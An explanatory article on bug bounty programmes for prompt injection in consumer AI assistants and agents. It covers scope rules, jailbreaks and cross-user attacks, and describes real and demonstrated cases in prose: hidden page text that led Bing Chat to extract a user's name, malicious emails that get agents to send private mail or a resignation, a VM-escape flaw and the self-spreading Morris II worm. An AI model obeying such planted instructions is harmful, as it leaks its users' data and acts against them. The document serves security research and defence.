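# Bug bounties for prompt injection in consumer AI products

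## What bug bounties and prompt injection are

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward programme, is an organisation's standing offer to pay outside researchers who report security flaws in its products. Prompt injection is an attack on systems built around large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. An attacker supplies text that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer.

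Bug bounties are much older than prompt injection. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) traces them to the browser company Netscape in 1995. Google started its own program in 2010 and paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Prompt injection only got its name in 2022, and companies that sell AI assistants to the public have had to decide how much of it bug bounties can cover.

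### How a bug bounty runs

A company first publishes rules listing the products researchers may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and how much it will pay. The rules also limit how researchers may test. OpenAI, for example, lets them use only their own accounts, and anyone who comes across another person's data must stop, report the flaw at once and delete all copies. In return, the company offers "safe harbour", meaning it treats testing within the rules as authorised research and not as an attack.

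*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) gives an inside account of how Google handles a report. The researcher describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could gain from it. A security engineer then triages the report, deciding whether it is valid, new and in scope, and how severe the flaw is. If the report is accepted, the engineer files a bug with the team that owns the product, and a panel votes on the reward, usually within two or three weeks. The panel can still decide that the report is a duplicate, or that the product is working as intended. After the product team fixes the flaw, a security engineer checks the fix. Most reports don't reach that stage because they don't identify anything for a product team to fix.

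Google publishes maximum rewards, which reviewers adjust for factors like how hard the flaw is to exploit and how good the report is. In the July 2024 table for its main programme, these maximums ranged from $200 for a minor flaw in a low-priority application to $101,010 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers.

The last step is disclosure. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. Google's policy, described in its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* as "We buy bugs, not silence", is to require reasonable notice as a condition of payment but not otherwise try to control what researchers publish.

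Atefi and colleagues studied security reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Google Chrome. Outsiders filed 12,221 of the 25,358 valid Chromium reports, and the flaws they found differed in type from those that internal teams found, so outside reports can complement a company's own testing. But they also differed from the flaws that attackers exploited, which limits their value, because a report is most useful when it lets the company fix a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found first. Higher rewards can somewhat influence which flaws outsiders report. Wang and colleagues found a clear rise in high-value flaws after Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, though the evidence that the increase raised the total number was weaker.

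Researchers get money, public credit and permission to test systems they could not otherwise lawfully probe. They also carry most of the risk, because programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions, so a researcher can spend weeks on a real flaw and earn nothing. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) reports that researchers are disappointed with companies' responses often enough that platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne have emerged as intermediaries.

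### Why a model mistakes content for instructions

A language model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text of any web page the system has opened and the model's own earlier output. The model continues the sequence by predicting the next token. Developers mark off the passages with labels called role tags, such as one for the user and another for the output of tools. They train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat text from tools as information rather than instructions. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

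*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass input to the database so that it can never run as a command. A model can't separate input from commands in this way, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be.

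In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside the models for the failure behind prompt injection. They wrapped identical passages of text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening, wrapped entirely in user tags. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with only 2%, which showed that the style of the text had overridden its tag.

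That measurement comes from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers detected the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where they detected the most. This correlation alone does not prove that a sentence on a web page gains a user's authority by sounding like a user, but it is what that explanation would predict.

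### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page advertising a holiday flat. The owner has added text, hidden from human visitors, instructing the assistant to describe the flat as the best in the city. The assistant obeys, and the user gets a glowing summary with no sign that anything is wrong. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no direct access to the victim's assistant and only has to place text where the assistant will read it.

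In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the assistant instead of putting them in a web page. For example, if the developer has told the summariser to keep its configuration private, an attacker might enter text in the chat box that makes it reveal the configuration anyway.

A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model produce content that its rules forbid. For example, the user with the same page open might make up a story about the flat to get the assistant to explain how to burgle it.

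People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, but Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, insists that they are different (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins its developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. The two can overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user imitates a higher-ranking role such as the developer, and an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page. Who gets hurt still matters for a bounty, because a jailbreaker usually attacks only their own session, while prompt injection can harm a user who did nothing wrong, such as someone who asked for a summary of a flat.

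*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first academic account of indirect injection. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. One target, very similar to the holiday-flat example, was a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the assistant Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers placed invisible instructions on a page, and Bing Chat followed them, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. It even accepted instructions from the page that it blocked when a user typed them.

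In one session, the hidden text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name. After answering a question about the weather, Bing Chat began chatting about the work of the user, a supposed journalist, got the user's name and offered a link with the name encoded in it. Opening the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The researchers played the journalist themselves and report only individual sessions, so the paper shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked.

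### How tools turn a bad answer into a harmful action

An assistant that can only write text can do limited damage. The user of the summariser ends up with a poor choice of flat. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, involving a rigged apartment listing, and a worse one involving an agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, email or payments to act on the user's behalf. The user asks the agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One of them, from an attacker, gets the agent to search the mailbox for bank statements and send them to him. The technique is the same in both cases, but the second does more harm because the agent can search a mailbox and send mail.

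Greshake and colleagues built a mock-up of such an assistant in 2023, with access to email, an address book and a memory. A malicious email made it look up the user's contacts and forward the attack to them, and their own assistants might then read it. An attack could also last across sessions, because the assistant stored part of it in memory and came under its control again when the user later asked it to recall their last conversation.

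Such tools are now in real products. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, includes an agent that views pages, clicks and types as its user would, so a successful attacker could in principle have it forward mail, send money or delete files. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated testing found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI found this attack before any known victim did, and in November 2025 it wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection to a significant degree. The demonstrations are better evidence of how harmful an attack could be than of how common attacks are.

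David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) offers a quicker test, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to data theft if it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Meta extended the idea in October 2025 with its "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent working without human supervision to have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally.

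Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers anything that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them can only alter things of little consequence, such as files in a sealed test environment. On either view, the agent that only summarises the holiday-flat page is fairly safe, but it would have all three properties if it could also read the user's mailbox and send email.

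### Why bounties and prompt injection fit badly

Bug bounties suit flaws like SQL injection. An engineer can reproduce the flaw by entering the same input, find the line of code that passes the input to the database unprotected, replace that line, and close the report.

The injection on the holiday-flat page may offer none of this. The assistant's code fetched the page and handed the text to the model, as its developer intended. The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so failing to reproduce the attack is only weak evidence that the report is wrong. After their first year of AI bounties, Google's staff wrote that when this happens they cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. An issue can also disappear and come back as the company retunes the model. To patch the flaw, a developer can train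 the model to resist the reported wording, but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. OpenAI describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with Bugcrowd as host and rewards from $200 to $20,000. From the start, the rules excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechTarget). OpenAI explained that fixing them often takes substantial research, and it directed such reports to a separate form. Issues with the content of prompts and responses were also out of scope unless they had a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a service the programme covered. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, counted 14 conventional flaws within a day, with an average reward of $1,287.50.

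The reasoning holds up well for jailbreaks. Google excluded them from its own AI bounty, opened in October 2023, because they typically affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and there may be infinitely many of them. The reasoning is less convincing for an indirect injection against an agent. There may be no patch for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the wrong text, but the damaging step often runs through ordinary software that a developer can change, for instance by making the agent ask the user before it sends an email.

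Google received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate across its other bounties. The count includes every kind of AI flaw the programme accepted, so it is only indirect evidence that prompt injection reports lead to changes.

Companies have since extended their bug bounties to some prompt injections, based on the harm an attack does to a victim. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI opened a second programme that covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive data (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes general jailbreaks.

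## Deciding which prompt injections are in scope

A company that pays for some prompt injections has to tell researchers which ones before they start work. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI word their rules differently, but most of what they accept or reject depends on four questions: whether the attack harms anyone other than the attacker, whether the harm is material, whether the company can make a discrete fix, and whether the issue is new. This order is practical because a triager can usually tell who the victim is from the report alone, but needs the company's internal records to tell whether the issue is new.

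### The four tests

One test is whether a prompt injection harms someone other than the attacker. This rules out self-injection, in which the only victim is the person who typed the instructions. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer assistant, excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. In its criteria for AI bug reports, published on 26 October 2023, Google (2023) accepted injections that are invisible to victims and change their accounts or assets, and excluded content that people generate in their own sessions. The victim can also be the company. Google accepts attacks that extract the exact design or weights of a confidential model, and OpenAI accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning.

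**Material harm.** OpenAI lists the kinds of agent attack it covers and requires reports of any other harmful agent action to show "plausible and material harm". Google excludes wrong outputs that offer no feasible path to harm, and anything an attacker could already do with other tools, such as finding an answer that is already online. Microsoft grades flaws by severity, and its consumer Copilot programme pays for those it rates Moderate, Important or Critical. It normally excludes attacks that depend on "extensive or unlikely user actions", so an attack with a serious outcome may not qualify if the victim would have to do a lot to make it work.

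For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward if the report shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Google has been less strict about remedies. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, the company accepted that abuse risks are often inherent to a feature and that the remedy may be a protection around it. Companies also disagree about whether documenting a flaw counts as fixing it. In a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, Microsoft excluded flaws that it addresses only by updating documentation. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, may pay a token $100 for such flaws.

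**Novelty.** Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about. Microsoft normally excludes whole patterns of vulnerability if it is "actively investigating broad mitigations" for them. Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warns researchers that it will probably close reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. Under these rules, a company doesn't have to pay for every rewording of the same injection, but researchers can't always know which patterns it is already working on.

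The two questions about harm seem to matter most. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. When vendors explained why they excluded something, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and only two said a patch was impossible.

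Piao and colleagues also found that vendors were more willing to accept flaws described by their result. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data through an AI system put it in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, and jailbreaking in 3 of 11. The samples are small, and the study stops in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI opened their current AI programmes.

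### Three sample reports

If a researcher persuades an assistant to insult them, the report is out of scope because nobody else is harmed. If the researcher instead hid text on a web page that made other people's assistants insult their users, there would be victims, but the harm would still be too slight. OpenAI names rude language as an example of a jailbreak it won't pay for.

A researcher who gets an assistant to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, harms no other user but may harm the company, depending on what the prompt contains. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted such a report only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Leaks that meet this condition are also easier to fix, because a developer can remove a password from a prompt but can't easily guarantee that a model will never repeat its instructions. Microsoft normally excludes all attempts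 to leak the system prompt. OpenAI accepts vulnerabilities that expose its proprietary information but doesn't say whether a system prompt counts. 0DIN, a separate programme that buys flaws in several companies' models, lists a $100 reward for prompt extraction.

In the third report, an assistant reads an email with hidden instructions, then summarises the recipient's whole mailbox and sends the summary to a stranger. This is data exfiltration, which means sending a victim's private data to an attacker. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists almost the same attack among Google's examples of qualifying bugs. The mailbox's owner is the victim, the loss of private mail is material, and the company could make the assistant ask before sending anything to a new address. The report should be in scope unless the company already knows about the weakness.

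### What the programmes cover

Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* summarised its scope. The table compares that scope with Google's earlier criteria and the other companies' rules.

| Programme | Prompt injections covered | Main exclusions | Where excluded reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, criteria of October 2023 | Injections invisible to victims that change their accounts or assets; injections into tools whose output drives decisions that directly affect victims | Jailbreaks and false content in the user's own session; known issues | A separate channel for content issues |
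| Google, AI programme of October 2025, as summarised by SecurityWeek | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment | Content-related issues, under which SecurityWeek lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues | Feedback tools inside each product |
| Microsoft, Copilot, page revised April 2026 | Injections with a security impact on other users, at Moderate severity or above | Injections that affect only the attacker; system-prompt leaks; code that the model only pretends to run | Microsoft's reporting portal, marked "AI derived harm" |
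| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Third-party text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent into a harmful action or a leak of sensitive data | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Occasional private campaigns for some jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, public bounty, May 2026 | Not named; the programme focuses on flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | A dedicated email address |

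OpenAI runs its safety programme alongside an older security programme, and its staff can move reports between the two. Suppose a researcher submits the mailbox attack as a safety issue, and OpenAI finds that the assistant accessed data without permission. Flaws that give access beyond a user's permissions belong in the security programme, so staff can move the report there even if the researcher didn't identify the cause correctly.

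The safety programme also covers links between agents and other services. Many of these links use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to email, databases or file storage. According to DIGIT, OpenAI wants reports of MCP flaws that cause real-world harm, such as actions carried out under someone else's account.

Anthropic's rules leave more to interpretation. An injection that made Claude Code run a command without the user's approval would seem to qualify as a way around the permission prompt. But if the user has turned on a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible. A policy may cover prompt injection without naming it. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Its disclosure policy never mentioned AI flaws, but it patched an injection that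 let attackers run arbitrary code.

Makers of AI browsers also differ on scope. Microsoft added Copilot Mode, the AI mode of its Edge browser, to its bounty in October 2025. OpenAI's new programme covers its Atlas browser, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Piao and colleagues found that the browser maker Brave did not count "AI misuse" or "issues with models" as valid vulnerabilities, though it offered an unpaid channel for them. That wording would plainly exclude a rude answer, but it is less clear whether it excludes a web page that hijacks the browser's assistant, because the model's mistake and the browser's permissions both contribute to the harm.

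*Perplexing* (2025), by the security company ActiveFence, describes hidden prompts that could make Perplexity's Comet browser display phishing links. ActiveFence says Perplexity reassessed the flaw after the initial disclosure and gave it a higher classification. A phishing link is a hard case for a scope rule because it is only text in an answer, yet it can lead a user to hand over a password.

The scope rules changed little in the first months of 2026, apart from OpenAI's new programme. Microsoft revised its consumer Copilot page once, on 7 April, to change the instructions for getting started. Its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty ran only from 17 February to 18 March, for participants in a hacking event. Microsoft still excluded injections that affect only the attacker, as well as insecure agents that users had built themselves. On 7 May Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme to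 new reports and directed researchers to the paid bounty.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope for Google's new AI programme. But OODA Loop reported that Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

Google bases the exclusion on the kind of result, although SecurityWeek described it by naming a technique. Google's statement in the same article is about "content-related issues". In the company's announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) likewise direct "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback tools inside each product. Those tools record the model version and the context of the conversation, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the model's behaviour and retrain the model.

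Google calls an attack a rogue action if it makes an AI product change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact, for example by unlocking a door. heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* also lists injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account among the bugs that qualify. Google already accepted such injections in 2023, and the new programme keeps them in scope.

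In 2023 Google tied its exclusion to content produced "in your own session". The 2025 announcement refers to content more generally. The exclusion clearly covers content that users produce for themselves, but it's less clear whether it covers attacks that only change what another person reads. In the holiday flat example, hidden text produces a glowing summary. Under the 2023 criteria, a researcher could argue that the summary feeds a decision that affects the victim. Under the 2025 programme, Google may well exclude it, because a single misleading summary changes no account, leaks nothing and doesn't persist, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the harms SecurityWeek lists.

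### Rules for testers

To demonstrate the mailbox attack, a researcher needs an account to target. Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts and never to try to access anyone else's data, so the researcher has to send the malicious email from one account and read it with an assistant connected to another. Meta asks researchers to use test accounts where possible and forbids interacting with another person's real account without the owner's explicit written consent.

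Companies also want to recognise the tests. Microsoft asks researchers to put the string "MSOBB" in the account name where possible. It requires a personal account for its consumer Copilot and required a work or school account for the Microsoft 365 event. Anthropic requires researchers to register with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts its bounty, and add their HackerOne name to their requests.

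Indirect injection needs extra care because the attack is in content that other people might open. A public web page with a working injection could hijack a stranger's agent as easily as the researcher's own. To stay within the rules, the researcher has to keep the page where only test accounts will find it.

An agent's tools often belong to other companies, which also complicates scope. OpenAI can authorise an attack on ChatGPT but not on the email service or online shop that ChatGPT is using. It therefore requires MCP tests to comply with any third party's terms of service. Anthropic excludes third-party systems from its disclosure policy and tells researchers to follow the owners' disclosure rules. Meta accepts some flaws in outside apps that connect to its products, but only if the researcher found them by passively viewing data sent to or from their own device, or had the other company's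 authorisation.

These limits can leave part of a real attack untested. If the damage depends on how a particular shop handles an order, and the shop forbids security testing, the researcher may have to stop after showing that the agent was about to place the order.

### Legal protection

Companies wrote their safe harbour clauses mainly for conventional security work. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Testing whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content may not count as security research in that sense, and it may also break the product's terms of service.

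*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI products, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

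Some companies had already offered researchers partial protection. OpenAI promised safe harbour in its security bounty for research on model issues if researchers followed its policy, though it would not normally pay for the results. Google pointed researchers to an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

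HackerOne (2026) published a standard clause for AI research on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action against it. It also agrees to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The clause covers both attempts to bypass a model's safety rules and ordinary security testing of AI systems.

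HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it doesn't give permission to test the other services an agent uses. Companies have to switch it on themselves, whereas HackerOne enables its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't change what a company pays for, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may have legal protection but receive no bounty.

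The protection a clause gives researchers depends partly on who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against a researcher who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. HackerOne advises against letting one side decide. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree, and look to established best practice if they can't. Anthropic's version gives a researcher less certainty in a dispute.

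### The case for paying for jailbreaks

Researchers have repeatedly asked Google to include jailbreaks in its bounty, and the company concedes that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". One argument for including them is that they can give early warning of worse attacks. Text that overrides a model's training in a researcher's own chat might also work when an attacker puts it on a web page. The company loses time to prepare if it learns of the text only when someone demonstrates it against a victim.

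Another argument is that bounties exclude many of the failures that reach the public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving the vendors they studied. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of these. The incident database relies heavily on media coverage, so it probably overstates newsworthy failures and misses breaches that companies fixed quietly. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through separate reporting channels, but they don't conclude that bounties should cover them.

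The companies reply that a bounty is the wrong tool for most jailbreaks and that they collect the warnings in other ways. Google uses in-product feedback, and Anthropic asks for jailbreak reports by email. So they don't ignore jailbreaks, but skilled researchers have little financial reason to look for them. A researcher can also turn a jailbreak into a qualifying report by showing that the same technique, planted in a web page or email, makes a victim's agent do something harmful. The company then still gets the warning, but the researcher has to do extra work, and the technique has to work when planted.

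Companies do pay for jailbreaks involving a few severe harms, in campaigns that researchers must apply or be invited to join. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous content. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to break its rules across a wide range of prompts. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

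The programme grew out of smaller campaigns. Anthropic first ran an invitation-only bounty on its released models, then offered access to a safety system it had not yet deployed. It later tested an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI (2025) invited a vetted group of researchers to a similar campaign on biological risks, with testing from 29 July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of its biological safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Applications were open from April to June.

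These campaigns avoid many of the problems that led Google to exclude jailbreaks. A fixed set of dangerous questions defines in advance which harm matters. Requiring a universal technique excludes the many jailbreaks that work on only one question. Paying the full prize only to the first success limits disputes over duplicates. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to develop ways of measuring their impact and sorting duplicates.

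The campaigns are very narrow, though. A jailbreak that gets burglary advice out of Claude is out of scope for both Anthropic's campaign on biological threats and its public bounty. 0DIN lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety rules, which suggests a broader market is possible, although it also excludes some subjects for some models.

Secrecy is another drawback. OpenAI's 2025 campaign put all prompts, outputs and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants need the company's express consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. There are good reasons to keep a working method for getting biological weapons information from a model private, but secrecy can also stop other developers from learning about a weakness their own models may share.

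## Telling attacks on one user from attacks that reach others

Single-user and cross-user attacks can both let a stranger read someone's private chats, but they exploit very different flaws. A single-user attack harms one victim each time it succeeds and reaches only what that victim's agent can reach. For example, hidden text on a web page might make a visitor's agent send its chat history to the attacker. A cross-user attack crosses the separation between accounts, so a single success exposes or changes what belongs to other users. For example, an attacker might change a number in a request to the company's server and get back another person's chat.

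A triager needs to know early whether a report describes an attack on one user or one that reaches others, because this affects who has to fix the flaw and how much the company pays. When Meta launched its Muse agent, for example, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) announced awards of up to $300,000, but no more than $130,000 for injections that affect one user.

### Why the harm usually stops at one account

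An agent normally acts with its user's permissions. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant used by Alice. When she asks for help, the system searches her mailbox for related messages and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. Bob can't search Alice's mailbox, but he can send her an email containing an injection. The injection can influence what the assistant retrieves and writes, allowing Bob to extract private information from her mailbox.

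Bob gains only Alice's access. If he gets her assistant to request Carol's mailbox, the mail server rejects the request because it carries Alice's credentials. The server makes this check in ordinary code, so the wording of Bob's email has no effect on it. The check is part of the isolation boundary, which separates each user's data and processes from other users'. Another common boundary is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps one user's agent apart from everyone else's.

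An injection can therefore reach other accounts in two ways. One is the failure of a component that many users share, such as:

- a cache, which stores answers for reuse and can give one user's answer to another if it labels them wrongly
- an identifier, which tells the server which record to fetch
- an access check, like the one on the mail server
- a virtual machine host, the physical computer on which many users' virtual machines run.

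An attack can also reach others when the agent has wider permissions than the person it is serving. A support assistant may be able to change any customer's account because it has to help whoever contacts it.

Alice's own account can also give her access to other people's data. Her mailbox contains messages from other people, and her work account may have access to her whole department's files. Someone who hijacks her assistant could learn a colleague's salary without crossing any boundary between accounts. The attack is still "single-user" because it used only Alice's permissions, even though the stolen data may concern many people.

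### Five cases in order of reach

| Case | What the attacker must control | What the victim must do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injection | Their own chat | Nothing, as there is no other victim | The attacker's own permissions |
| Lure for a chosen victim | An email, invitation or page that the victim's agent will read | Use the agent on it, and sometimes approve an action | The victim's permissions |
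| Published lure | A page or post that many people's agents will read | The same, separately for each victim | The victims' permissions, how many agents read it and how often it works |
| Injection that persists or spreads | Text that an agent will store or copy into messages | Keep using the agent | Each victim's permissions, and whether the text survives storage and copying |
| Break in the isolation boundary | Often only an ordinary account | Usually nothing | How much lies behind the failed component |

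Some companies, including Microsoft, exclude self-injection from their bounties. But a serious flaw can look like self-injection when a researcher tests it only on their own accounts, as the rules require. The triager therefore has to determine whether someone else could have delivered the same text.

An attacker can target a chosen victim with just an email. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers put a prompt injection in the subject line of an email to a Gmail account. Google's Gemini assistant then opened a web address containing the subject line of another email the user had received, revealing it to whoever ran the site.

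Other lures require the victim to do more. In September 2026 an outside researcher reported a flaw in Muse that could expose the emails and files in a user's virtual machine, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The attacker first had to trick the user into asking Muse to process a link. The user then had to select "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Each step gives the victim a chance to stop, though an attacker who knows the victim can make the link look like something the victim was expecting.

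Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported a chain of flaws through which one malicious web page could expose a user's chats. An attacker could send a page like that to one person or post it where thousands would find it. Posting it could affect more people, but each successful attack would achieve the same thing. The attacker would also give up control over who the victims are, and the attack would still have to work separately on each visitor's agent.

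Attacks at the far end of the table may harm people who have never used the agent. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes flaws that could let a Muse agent escape its virtual machine and interact with the host or with other users' machines. Meta's engineers found them before launch. According to Koebler's source at the company, at least one could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases.

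An attacker who exploits such a flaw doesn't need to trick anyone, because they can start from their own agent. A report that begins with a researcher hijacking their own agent may belong at either end of the table, depending on what the agent reached. A break in the boundary may not involve an injection. The largest award in Muse's bounty was for a failed authentication check, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

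### Injections that persist or spread

Greshake and colleagues showed in a mock-up that an injection stored in an agent's memory can resume in a later conversation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, sorts injections into those that last for one session, those that return only when the assistant happens to retrieve the stored text, and those that persist without depending on retrieval.

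Persistence is more dangerous if the attacker can also keep sending new instructions through what security engineers call a command-and-control channel. By the survey's definition, only two of the 36 incidents involved command and control through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT in October 2024 and one against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. In some others, the injection started conventional malware, which then set up its own channel and made itself persistent on the computer. Clearing the assistant's memory would not remove that malware, so a triager needs to know where the persistent part of an attack is stored.

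Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) how an injection could spread by itself, in an attack they called Morris II. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the injected text into three parts: a jailbreak that gets the model to prioritize the text, an instruction to copy the text into the model's output, and the harmful task itself. An email assistant stores the incoming message, later retrieves it while drafting another email, and copies it into the draft. When that email arrives, the recipient's assistant can repeat these steps.

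The researchers tested Morris II in a closed system, using 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The infected assistants added sensitive details from their users' mail to the emails they generated. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to send more than five messages to equally vulnerable assistants to infect more than one other on average, which is roughly what an outbreak needs to grow.

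The recipient doesn't have to click anything, but their assistant must store, retrieve and process incoming mail automatically. Many real recipients would use a different assistant or none, so the figure from the closed system can't predict how far a worm would travel on public email. The experiment shows a worm is feasible, but nobody observed this one outside the laboratory.

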